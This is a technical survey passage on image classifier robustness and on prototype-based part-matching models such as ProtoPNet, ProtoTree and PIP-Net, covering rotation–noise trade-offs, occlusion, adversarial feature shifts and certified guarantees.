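With $p = 0.7$, a classifier that is right on 95% of rotated images can be right on at most 59% under noise. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right on 70% of images under either change.

This theorem has less to do with rotation than it appears to. The proof applies a known conflict between accuracy and noise resistance at each angle separately, so the same inequality holds for upright images. According to the *Supplementary Material*, the permitted noise can also imitate any of the rotations. In this problem, accuracy on rotated images therefore can't fall below accuracy under noise, whereas the noise-trained MNIST network did well under noise but its accuracy fell sharply under shifts. Kamath and colleagues leave open the gap between the theorem and the gradual trade-off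 in their experiments.

Those experiments covered four sets of small images. Training networks on a wider range of random rotations made their labels more consistent under rotation but less robust to noise. Rotation-equivariant networks showed the same pattern. Training against stronger noise made labels less consistent under rotation. For one network, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the researchers also compared ways of training on both rotation and noise. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the test rotations could be any angle.

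| Training | Unmodified | Noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Both at once, at full strength | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotations, then both in rising steps | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

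Noise training slightly lowered accuracy on rotated photos, from 34.0% to 33.1%, so by this measure it gave no protection against rotation. Training in sequence failed because the model lost in the second stage what it had learned in the first. The last row uses a curriculum that widens the rotations from 120° to 180° and raises the noise from 2 to 8 steps as training proceeds. It beat full-strength training on every measure but remained about 9 points below the best result under noise and 21 below the best under rotation.

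### A rotation-proof representation under occlusion

Robustness that comes from a network's design can have a cost too. S2P-Net, the rotation-invariant classifier for machine parts described earlier, keeps only the strengths of the waves around circles in the image. Suppose an occluder changes a single one of the 128 points on a circle, point $j$, by an amount $a$. The coefficient of the wave that repeats $k$ times changes by

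$$a\,e^{-2\pi i k j/128},$$

a complex number of length $|a|$ for every $k$. One damaged point therefore disturbs all the waves on its circle equally. In a convolutional network, the harm stays mostly in the cells near the damage.

Heruth covered parts of the test images with squares of various sizes and averaged accuracy over the square sizes, twelve rotation angles and five training runs. One variant of S2P-Net spaces its circles evenly, and the other spaces them logarithmically so that enlarging the object only shifts the pattern from one circle to the next.

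| Average accuracy | S2P-Net, even circles | S2P-Net, logarithmic circles | Plain convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 63.3% | 54.5% | 76.7% |
| Pixel noise over the whole image | 51.5% | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Object shrunk to 0.6 of its size | 52.2% | 72.6% | 20.8% |

The variant that coped best with shrinking did worst under occlusion. S2P-Net was at no clear disadvantage when noise covered the whole image, which fits the explanation that its weakness is local damage. But the gap under occlusion could have other causes. S2P-Net has 6,564 trainable weights, compared with 2.1 million in the convolutional network, and it was already 4 to 6 points behind on centred, uncovered objects of normal size. The dataset is also very small. The convolutional network learned to handle rotation from rotated training images, so it didn't need the Fourier step for that.

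### How far the conflict reaches

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem assumes a strong clue that occupies a single pixel, weak clues that are independent and interchangeable, and noise just large enough to reverse all the weak clues. Photographs meet none of these conditions exactly. Tramèr and Boneh also point out a way around the conflict on CIFAR-10. Rotated images there have black corners, so a program could send images with black corners to a model specialized for rotation and the rest to one specialized for noise. Averaged over the two attacks, it would do as well as the specialized models, but an attacker who combines rotation with noise would still defeat it.

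Training on both noise and rotation recovers most of the robustness gained by training on each alone, at least for moderate rotations. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever attack did more harm to each photo, with rotations of up to 30°. When the attacker could choose either attack for each photo, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 8.7% for a network trained only on noise. A network as robust to each attack as one trained on that attack alone could have reached 71.0%. Combining the two attacks at reduced strength lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

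Rowe and colleagues added the combined attack to the training itself:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified | Noise | Rotation and shift | Noise on top of rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The more harmful of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% |
| Random choice of noise, rotation and shift, or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

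The last network came within 4 points of the noise specialist and 6 of the rotation specialist, and it withstood the combined attack ten times as often as the noise specialist. Robustness to one change therefore fails to carry over to the other mostly because of what the network was trained on, and the unavoidable trade-off between the two looks small. Kamath and colleagues found a larger trade-off, probably in part because their photos could be rotated by any angle.

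More data may or may not close the remaining gap. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training photos perfectly and lost accuracy only on new ones. More training photos might help there, whereas no amount of data can help in the artificial problem. None of these three groups used a dataset of more than 100,000 images, so their results don't show what happens with the hundreds of millions of images that helped the best networks in Abbas and Deny's pose study.

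Protection can also carry over in only one direction. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a noise-robust CIFAR-10 network and briefly trained it further against one attack at a time. Their full collection has 21 attacks, including fog, blur, compression and elastic warping. Training against pixel noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training against most of those attacks weakened robustness to noise. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Part of the asymmetry may arise because the network already resisted noise and so had more of that resistance to lose.

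By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that convolutional networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers resisted pixel noise better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. This doesn't directly contradict Kamath and colleagues, who kept the network design the same and trained on wider and wider rotations. The theory supports the result less strongly than the measurements do, because it shows that an equivariant network is equally sensitive to noise at every angle, not that the sensitivity is small. The measurements may also overstate robustness, since both attacks follow gradients, and on MNIST a gradient search had overstated a network's robustness more than fivefold.

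## How part-matching classifiers reach a decision

Part-matching models differ from ordinary classifiers in the steps after the backbone. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard design, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and most later models change one or two of its steps.

### ProtoPNet step by step

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, and gave each species ten prototypes. The network processes a new photo in five steps.

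1. The backbone turns the 224 by 224 pixel photo into a feature map of 7 by 7 cells. Two extra layers shorten each cell's feature vector to between 128 and 512 numbers, each between 0 and 1.
2. The network computes the squared distance $d_{ij}^2 = \|z_i - p_j\|^2$ between the vector $z_i$ in every cell and every prototype $p_j$. With 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes, that makes 98,000 distances.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, which is high when the distance is small.
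4. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match over all cells. This is the prototype's similarity score $g_j$.
5. It multiplies the scores by weights $w_{cj}$ and adds them up to get the score $s_c$ of each class $c$.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$g_j = \max_i\; \log\frac{d_{ij}^2 + 1}{d_{ij}^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad s_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, g_j .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives these values:

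| Squared distance $d^2$ | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The similarity rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so a near-exact match counts far more than a fair one. The similarity can't exceed 9.21, whereas a cell in an ordinary network can give a class any number of points. Step 4 also discards position, so a beak prototype can match in any cell, and the model doesn't check that the beak is attached to a head.

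In an invented example, a photo shows a goldfinch and the model has two species with three prototypes each.

| Prototype | $d^2$ at the best cell | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch face | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Goldfinch wing bar | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Goldfinch tail | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Warbler face | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Warbler wing | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Warbler breast | 0.04 | 3.26 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the goldfinch scores 8.07 and the warbler 5.85. The table also shows why the model chose the goldfinch. The face and wing bar were the main reasons, and the yellow breast is why the warbler came close. In a real case from Chen and colleagues, a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a head prototype of its species and 4.4 against a wing prototype.

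To show a user where a prototype matched, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photo and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. The rectangle marks where the match was strongest but does not show which pixels influenced the grid cell.

### Training, and tying prototypes to real patches

Training needs only the species labels, not the positions of beaks or wings. It has three stages, which can repeat.

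In the first stage, the backbone and the prototypes learn together while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The training loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong labels:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}}\;\min_i\, d_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\min_{j\,\notin\,\text{own class}}\;\min_i\, d_{ij}^2$$

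The sum runs over the $n$ training photos, and the distances are those of photo $k$. Lowering the cluster cost, Clst, moves at least one cell of each photo closer to a prototype of the photo's own species, while lowering the separation cost, Sep, moves all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. The −0.5 weights also help, because a goldfinch prototype that matches warblers lowers the warbler score on warbler photos, which raises the loss. Prototypes therefore tend to match parts that distinguish their species from others.

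After this stage, a prototype is still a list of numbers that may not correspond to anything in any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training photo of the same species. Each prototype is then the feature vector of a real image patch, which the program can display.

Projection could change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem requires a lead of at least $20\log 2$, or about 13.9 points, so it covers only clear decisions. In practice, the main safeguard is the training loss, which keeps prototypes close to real patches before projection.

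The third stage adjusts only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. The final model then relies mostly on positive evidence ("it has a goldfinch's face") and little on elimination ("it doesn't have a warbler's breast").

### Variants that change one step

*Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the common form of these models, which compute a similarity for each cell, take the maximum over cells and then take a weighted sum. Each of the best-known variants changes a different part of this form or of ProtoPNet.

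**ProtoTree** (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree that has one prototype at each branching point. If $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest cell, the image goes right with weight $e^{-d}$ and left with weight $1 - e^{-d}$. During training, every image follows all branches, and the prediction averages the class probabilities stored at the ends, weighted by the product of the weights along each path. At test time, the tree can instead send the image only to the right when $e^{-d} > 0.5$ (that is, $d < 0.69$) and only to the left otherwise. This lowered accuracy on the bird photos from 82.2% to 82.1%.

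A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the branches that favoured no species, which left about 202 prototypes, and the tree compared each photo with about eight of them. They projected the prototypes once, after training, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

A tree can also use the absence of a part as evidence. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. But the tree can't distinguish a hidden part from a missing one. If a leaf covers the red chest, the tree may send the photo down the wrong branch, where the remaining questions are about other birds.

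**Deformable ProtoPNet** changes the shape of a prototype. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, wanted to allow for changes of pose, so they built each prototype from four or nine smaller parts that can move relative to one another. For each position on the feature map, a small function predicts how far each part should shift. The model then compares each part with the features at its shifted place and adds up the results:

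$$g_{a,b} = \sum_{m,n} \hat p_{m,n}\cdot \hat z_{\,a+m+\Delta_1,\; b+n+\Delta_2}$$

Here $(a,b)$ is the centre of the prototype on the grid, $(m,n)$ is a part's normal place within it, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the predicted shifts. All the vectors $\hat p$ and $\hat z$ have the same length, so the sum depends only on the angles between them. The similarity score is again the maximum of this sum over all positions.

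The shifts let a wing part move away from a head part but don't change the feature vectors, so if tilting the bird changes the vector for "wing", moving the part doesn't restore the original. The shifts also added little accuracy in some tests. With a ResNet-50 backbone and four-part prototypes, the model scored 86.4% with and without them, but with VGG-16 and nine-part prototypes, they raised accuracy from 67.9% to 73.8%. All prototypes at the same position share the same shifts, which Donnelly and colleagues list as a limitation.

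**PIP-Net**, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, treats each of the backbone's output channels (768 for the small ConvNeXt) as a prototype, instead of storing vectors and measuring distances. In every cell, a softmax function turns the channel values into shares that add up to 1, so that ideally each cell belongs to a single prototype. A prototype's largest share over all cells is its presence score, between 0 and 1. Each class score is a weighted sum of presence scores, with no negative weights. If none of the relevant prototypes is present, every class scores near zero, and the model can decline to answer.

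PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it sees any labels. The training program makes two altered versions of each photo, both still recognisable to a person, and penalises the model if matching cells in the two versions get different prototypes. A second penalty stops the model from assigning every cell to the same prototype. This training addresses a weakness of ProtoPNet, whose loss rewards features that are common to a class whether or not they look alike. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, and a model like ProtoPNet could learn one prototype for both. PIP-Net needed about four prototypes per photo to support the predicted bird species. It can't separate classes that differ only in how many times a part appears, because it doesn't count parts.

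ProtoViT, described in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024), uses a vision transformer as its backbone. It subtracts the class token from each patch vector, which leaves what distinguishes the patch from the image as a whole. Each prototype consists of four sub-prototypes, which the model matches to patches greedily. It pairs the sub-prototype and patch with the highest cosine similarity, removes both, and repeats until all four sub-prototypes have a partner, with each new patch adjacent to the last. The score is the sum of the four similarities. Training can switch off sub-prototypes that don't fit with the rest, and the model then scales up the sum to compensate, multiplying it by 4/3 if one of the four is off.

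*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) loosens the shape further by making each prototype an unordered set of any number of vectors, because features such as horns have irregular outlines. The model matches the whole set jointly to the patches of a frozen transformer, and can opt out rather than force a match.

### Matching against example images

A classifier can also do without learned prototypes and compare the photo with training images directly. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two such classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on the features of an ordinary ResNet-50. Both work in three stages:

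1. Compare the photo's averaged feature vector with that of every training image, and keep the 50 nearest.
2. Re-rank these 50 by how well their best five pairs of cells match the photo's.
3. Return the most common label among the top 20.

The two classifiers differ in the second stage. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one set of heaps of earth into another. Each of the photo's 49 cells is a heap, and moving earth between two cells takes more work when their features differ more. The program finds the plan that takes the least work over all 2,401 pairs of cells, then scores the image by the five pairs that carry the most earth. CHM-Corr uses a separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, to match each cell of the photo with one cell of the other image. It then drops unimportant cells, computes the similarity of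 the remaining pairs and adds up the five highest values. Both classifiers treat a cell as important if it resembles the other image as a whole.

These classifiers can use new classes or corrected examples without retraining, since the training set serves as their memory. They are much slower than ResNet-50 because they compare every photo with 50 others cell by cell.

*Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a pretrained transformer, such as DINOv2, and ten example images per class, with no further training. A separate segmentation program finds the object, and a standard algorithm divides it into about 8 or 12 segments. The classifier averages the transformer's patch vectors within each segment. It then matches a segment of the photo with a segment of an example only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, and chooses the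 class with the most matches. For example, if four segments match goldfinches and one matches a warbler, it chooses "goldfinch".

Every match has equal weight, so a user only has to count the matches. The method scored 82.2% on birds and 90.0% on breeds of cats and dogs, but only 44.8% on car models, which differ in details that the pretrained features may not separate. With features from CLIP instead of DINOv2, it reached 64.0% on the cars.

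### The case for deciding by parts

Chen and colleagues start from how people justify difficult identifications. A birdwatcher points to the head and the wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical ones. An explanation made for an ordinary network after the fact, such as a heatmap, may not reflect how the network reached its answer. A ProtoPNet reaches its answer by adding up the same similarity scores that appear in its explanation. The standard Ma and colleagues set is that "all calculations can be visibly checked".

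*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes stand for meaningful parts of the data. The third reason is the weakest, since the survey also reports that prototypes often cover background, duplicate one another or match regions that people find dissimilar.

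Even a bad prototype can be useful if a person can see it. One ProtoTree used a green leaf to tell a grey catbird from a black tern, because the training photos usually show terns against sky or water. Displaying the tree exposed this shortcut, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Because a part-matching classifier adds up a separate score for each part, hiding one part removes only the points it contributed. The covering object adds few points unless it looks like a stored part. In the goldfinch example, suppose a branch hides the wing, and the best remaining match for each species' wing prototype has a squared distance of 1.5 and a score of 0.51. The goldfinch then scores 5.54 and the warbler 4.75, so the classifier still answers "goldfinch". In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, an umbrella in front of the object adds evidence for "umbrella". Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues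 made the independence of part scores a design goal of PIP-Net. They cite earlier work in which a network changed its answer from "monkey" to "human" when a guitar covered part of the monkey.

Part-matching classifiers gain transparency and lose little accuracy on undisturbed bird photos. The two figures in each row below come from the same backbone. The rows aren't comparable with one another because some tests used cropped photos and others used full ones.

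| Model | Backbone | Accuracy | Black-box counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| EMD-Corr | ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| CHM-Corr | ResNet-50 | 83.3% | 85.8% |

It is less certain whether people do catch errors this way. Nguyen and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether a classifier's label was right. On birds, volunteers who saw CHM-Corr's matched patches rejected 53% of its wrong labels, while those who saw only ResNet-50's label and confidence rejected 41% of its wrong labels. On everyday ImageNet objects, the group with no explanation was the most accurate overall, at 81.6%, compared with 78.9% for the EMD-Corr group and 77.2% for the CHM-Corr group. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 51 people explanations from three models, including their own and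 PIP-Net, and the participants recognised only 35% to 46% of the wrong predictions.

The vector in each cell must also describe what is in that cell for people to be able to check a match by eye and for a hidden part to have only a limited effect. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested five part-matching models with transformer backbones by encoding each explained region without the rest of the photo, and accuracy on birds fell by 33 to 82 points.

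## How the feature extractor's errors reach the matching scores

The matching layer of a part-matching model receives only the backbone's feature vectors (49 of them in ProtoPNet), so a disturbance that changes those vectors also changes their distances to the prototypes.

### From a shifted vector to a changed score

Suppose a disturbance moves the vector in one cell from $z$ to $z'$, and $p$ is a prototype. By the triangle inequality, one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, so

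$$\big|\,\|z'-p\| - \|z-p\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|z'-z\|.$$

When a cell's vector shifts, its distance to the prototype changes by at most the size of the shift. If no cell's vector moves by more than $s$, the smallest distance over all cells, which gives the best match, also changes by at most $s$.

A small shift can still lower ProtoPNet's similarity score a lot, because the score changes fastest close to a match. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, as before, moving a vector from the prototype to a distance of 0.1 lowers its score from 9.2 to 4.6. Moving it from a distance of 1 to 1.1 lowers its score only from 0.69 to 0.60.

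A shift of 0.1 is small for these vectors. Each has at least 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and changing every number by 0.01 moves the vector by $0.01\sqrt{128}$, or 0.11. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the head scored 6.5 and the wing 4.4, which correspond to distances of about 0.04 and 0.11 with the same $\varepsilon$. If both vectors moved 0.1 directly away from their prototypes, their scores would fall to 4.0 and 3.1, so the better match would lose twice as many points.

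The same reasoning gives limits on the class scores. In the invented goldfinch example from the previous section, the goldfinch class scored 8.07 and the warbler class 5.85. The table shows the worst case, in which every goldfinch distance grows by the full shift and every warbler distance shrinks by it.

| Largest shift of any cell's vector | Goldfinch scores at least | Warbler scores at most |
|---|---|---|
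| 0 | 8.07 | 5.85 |
| 0.05 | 7.01 | 6.66 |
| 0.1 | 6.18 | 7.75 |

No shift of up to 0.05 can change the answer, but a shift of 0.1 might.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) gives an early example of such a change. It tested a forerunner of ProtoPNet that compares whole images of handwritten digits with 15 prototypes. After adversarial noise was added to a picture of a 2, its nearest prototype was a 0. Across the noisy test set, distances to the correct digit's prototypes had almost the same distribution as distances to the prototypes of the nearest wrong digit.

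### What each disturbance does to a match

**Rotation** moves a part and changes its appearance. If a tilted bird's head lands in a different cell, the search over all cells still finds it. But the rotation also changes the head's vector, usually taking it further from the prototype, and searching other cells cannot undo that. Even a sideways move leaves the score unchanged only if it carries the part exactly from one cell to the next. Smaller moves alter the vector slightly, which is also why one-pixel shifts changed the nearest neighbours of DINOv2's features.

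**Scaling** changes how much of the bird each cell covers, but ProtoPNet compares each prototype at only one size. A prototype is the vector of a single cell in a training photo, so it represents a part at the size it had there. If the bird is half as large, the cell that held the head also takes in the neck and some of the branch. If the bird is twice as large, the head spreads over about four cells.

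Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by cropping each photo to a rectangle around the bird. Their three ProtoPNets trained on full photos scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, compared with 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% for the same backbones on cropped photos. Full photos also contain more background and show the bird in less detail, so size explains only part of the gap.

**Occlusion** makes the model match a prototype to the wrong place. If a leaf hides the head, the head prototype still gets a score from the most similar cell, which may contain a patch of breast or the leaf itself. The formula never gives a negative score, so a hidden part and a part that looks wrong can get the same low score.

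**Local noise** can create a false match by changing only one cell's vector. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 to small areas of bird photos. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than its head. The noise made the explanation wrong, but the model still classified the species correctly.

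A disturbance can also change the label while the strongest match in the explanation stays the same. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, describe a hypothetical penguin classifier whose strongest match in two pictures is the same royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8 both times. It labels one picture a royal penguin and the other an emperor penguin because two weaker matches differ.

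### Why the highlighted part is not the whole story

Pixels far from the part can also shift the feature vectors. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated the share of the image that a cell can depend on, averaged over all cells. This share was 100% for most backbones in earlier part-matching models. The lowest was about 70%, for VGG19.

Carmichael and colleagues object that highlighting only a small rectangle as the explanation assumes each cell of the feature map describes the matching place in the photo. A network could swap the rows and columns of its feature map before the matching step. Every similarity score would stay the same, since the model takes the maximum over all cells, but the rectangle would appear somewhere else.

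Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the rectangle affect a prototype's score. For each test photo of a bird, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew a rectangle around the top 10% of its map. They then ran a gradient attack to lower that score, changing only pixels outside the rectangle. If the rectangle contained everything the score depended on, the attack would not change it.

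The table gives results for four part-matching models with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Drop in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The attack targeted one prototype's score, so the loss of accuracy was a side effect. An attack aimed at the label would probably reduce accuracy more. The attack also moved ProtoPNet's highlighted rectangle. The rectangles from before and after the attack had an average intersection over union of 76%.

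The way a model computes similarity seems to affect how much of the shift reaches the score. TesNet projects each cell's vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance, so its score has no steep peak near a match. When Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from TesNet's training loss, its score still dropped only 1.6% to 2.2%, which suggests that the similarity function keeps the drop small. A steady score doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same, though. TesNet lost 5.8 points of accuracy, more than ProtoPool did. ProtoTree's score dropped by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell the most, perhaps because a small change at one branching point can send a photo down the wrong path.

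ProtoPNet's score dropped by 7.0% with a VGG16 backbone, compared with 23.7% with ResNet-34. Sacha and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to VGG16's smaller receptive field. Accuracy still fell by 6.1 points with VGG16, compared with 8.2 points with ResNet-34.

They tried two remedies during training. One hides random rectangles of the photos behind grey or noise. The other passes each photo through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out. It then penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The second pass makes training about 40% longer.

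| ProtoPNet training | Birds: drop in score | Birds: accuracy before and after | Cars: drop in score | Cars: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 28.4% | 88.1%, 78.1% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 78.6%, 77.0% | 28.3% | 88.1%, 77.8% |
| Random masking and the alignment penalty | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% | 1.3% | 88.0%, 86.4% |

Random masking alone gave the best accuracy on birds both before and after the attack, but on cars it had no effect without the penalty. Training can remove much of the outside influence without changing the network's design, so that influence isn't an unavoidable result of matching parts. Sacha and colleagues don't report an attack on the label itself, so these gains don't measure general robustness.

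### Limiting what each cell can depend on

Carmichael and colleagues instead changed the design so that their model, PixPNet, takes its feature map from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each cell depends on less of the image. PixPNet draws its heatmap from each cell's exact receptive field instead of enlarging the grid. Each class score is the plain sum of its ten similarity scores.

They tested several backbones on uncropped bird photos:

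| Backbone | Average share of the image one cell can depend on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, earlier layer | 8% | 72.9% |
| VGG13, earlier layer | 10% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 16% | 76.4% |
| VGG13, later layer | 34% | 78.1% |
| VGG16, later layer | 53% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

In a 224-pixel image, 10% of the area is about a 70 by 70 pixel square. Accuracy was 6.5 points lower with that square than with the full image, a much smaller gap than the 20 points between the 17-pixel BagNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Part of the 6.5-point gap may come from using a shallower network. Comparisons with other part-matching models are less certain, because Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code, and the code of the later models they checked, used test photos to guide training, which can inflate published accuracy.

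Carmichael and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap marks the pixels that produce a score. They started from an image of random pixels, put back the photo's pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and measured what share it took to restore the original similarity score. With the VGG13 backbone in the table's second row, restoring the score took 13.0% of the pixels using PixPNet's heatmap and 84.1% using the usual enlarged map. A user who looks only at the usual rectangle can therefore miss most of the pixels behind the score.

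A small receptive field limits how far a disturbance spreads, but it doesn't make each cell less sensitive to that disturbance. When Carmichael and colleagues added random noise to the photos, prototypes stayed on the same body parts 45.0% of the time with the VGG13 backbone and 64.7% of the time with ResNeXt. The backbones differ in more than their receptive fields, but a cell that depends on fewer pixels has fewer values over which to average out the noise.

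*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared PixPNet with an ordinary ResNet on pictures from an image generator. The researchers disturbed the generator's internal code, which changes the picture itself instead of adding noise to its pixels. PixPNet's predicted label changed more often than the ResNet's in all four settings. The researchers also classified many randomly disturbed copies and combined the answers. In that test, which model was more accurate depended on the amount of noise, and PixPNet was more accurate at one of the lower levels.

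### When a shift does not change the answer

By the triangle inequality, a feature vector's distance to a prototype changes by at most the distance the vector moves. This bound allows backbone errors to change the matching scores but doesn't guarantee that they will. A vector can move around a prototype while staying the same distance from it. Scores for every species can also fall together without changing the ranking.

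Very good matches are an exception. If a vector is 0.04 from a prototype and moves by 0.1 in any direction, its new distance is at least 0.06. The woodpecker's head score would then drop from 6.5 to between 4.0 and 5.5. The label would stay the same if the woodpecker's lead were large enough.

For some prototype models, a proof can show that the label survives. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives a short one for classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype. Let the nearest prototype of the right class be at distance $a$ and the nearest prototype of any other class at distance $b$. A change of size $r$ can increase $a$ to at most $a + r$ and reduce $b$ to at least $b - r$. The label is therefore safe as long as

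$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, prove a similar guarantee for a model that weighs many prototypes, counting the presence of some and the absence of others as evidence for a class. They tested versions without a backbone, which compare the pixels of MNIST digits directly with stored images, against an attacker who could change each image by a total distance of up to 1.

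| Model | Unmodified images | Under attack | Proven safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-prototype classifier | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Saralajew and colleagues' model | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| The same model, trained to enlarge the guarantee | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

The proofs cover far fewer images than the models still classified correctly under attack. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this gap to the repeated use of the triangle inequality in their proof. Each use assumes the worst case, and the worst cases for different prototypes rarely occur together. The models are also weak classifiers compared with an ordinary network, which labels over 99% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly.

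The guarantee applies to the space in which the model measures distances, which is the feature space when the model has a backbone. It therefore covers shifts in the features, not changes to the photo. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) connects the two. Suppose that near a given photo the backbone stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, called its Lipschitz constant. If the label is safe against feature shifts of up to $r$, it is safe against image changes of up to $r/L$, because such a change moves the features by at most $L \cdot r/L = r$.

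An ordinary backbone has no useful limit on $L$. In the goldfinch example, the label was safe for feature shifts of up to 0.05. If the backbone could stretch distances tenfold, the guarantee would cover image changes only up to 0.005. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that allows only one colour value in the whole photo to change by one brightness step.

Khan and colleagues therefore trained the backbone to stretch less by adding random noise to each image and penalising the network if the features moved too far. On MNIST, this backbone combined with a nearest-prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model with an ordinary backbone failed almost completely, including the one with prototypes. Because the training penalised stretching only at randomly sampled points, the accuracy is measured, not guaranteed.

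### Why a cap on each score is not enough

ProtoPNet has one built-in protection, a cap of about 9.2 points on each prototype's score. But like the clipping in certified defences, the cap works only if a patch can affect just a small share of the evidence. ProtoPNet also counts the best match at full value, whereas an ordinary network divides each cell's points by 49.

In the goldfinch example, one false match is enough to change the prediction. If a patch brings a single cell within 0.2 of the warbler's face prototype, that prototype's score rises from 0.98 to 3.26, giving the warbler a total of 8.13 against the goldfinch's 8.07. An exact match would raise the warbler's total to 14.08.

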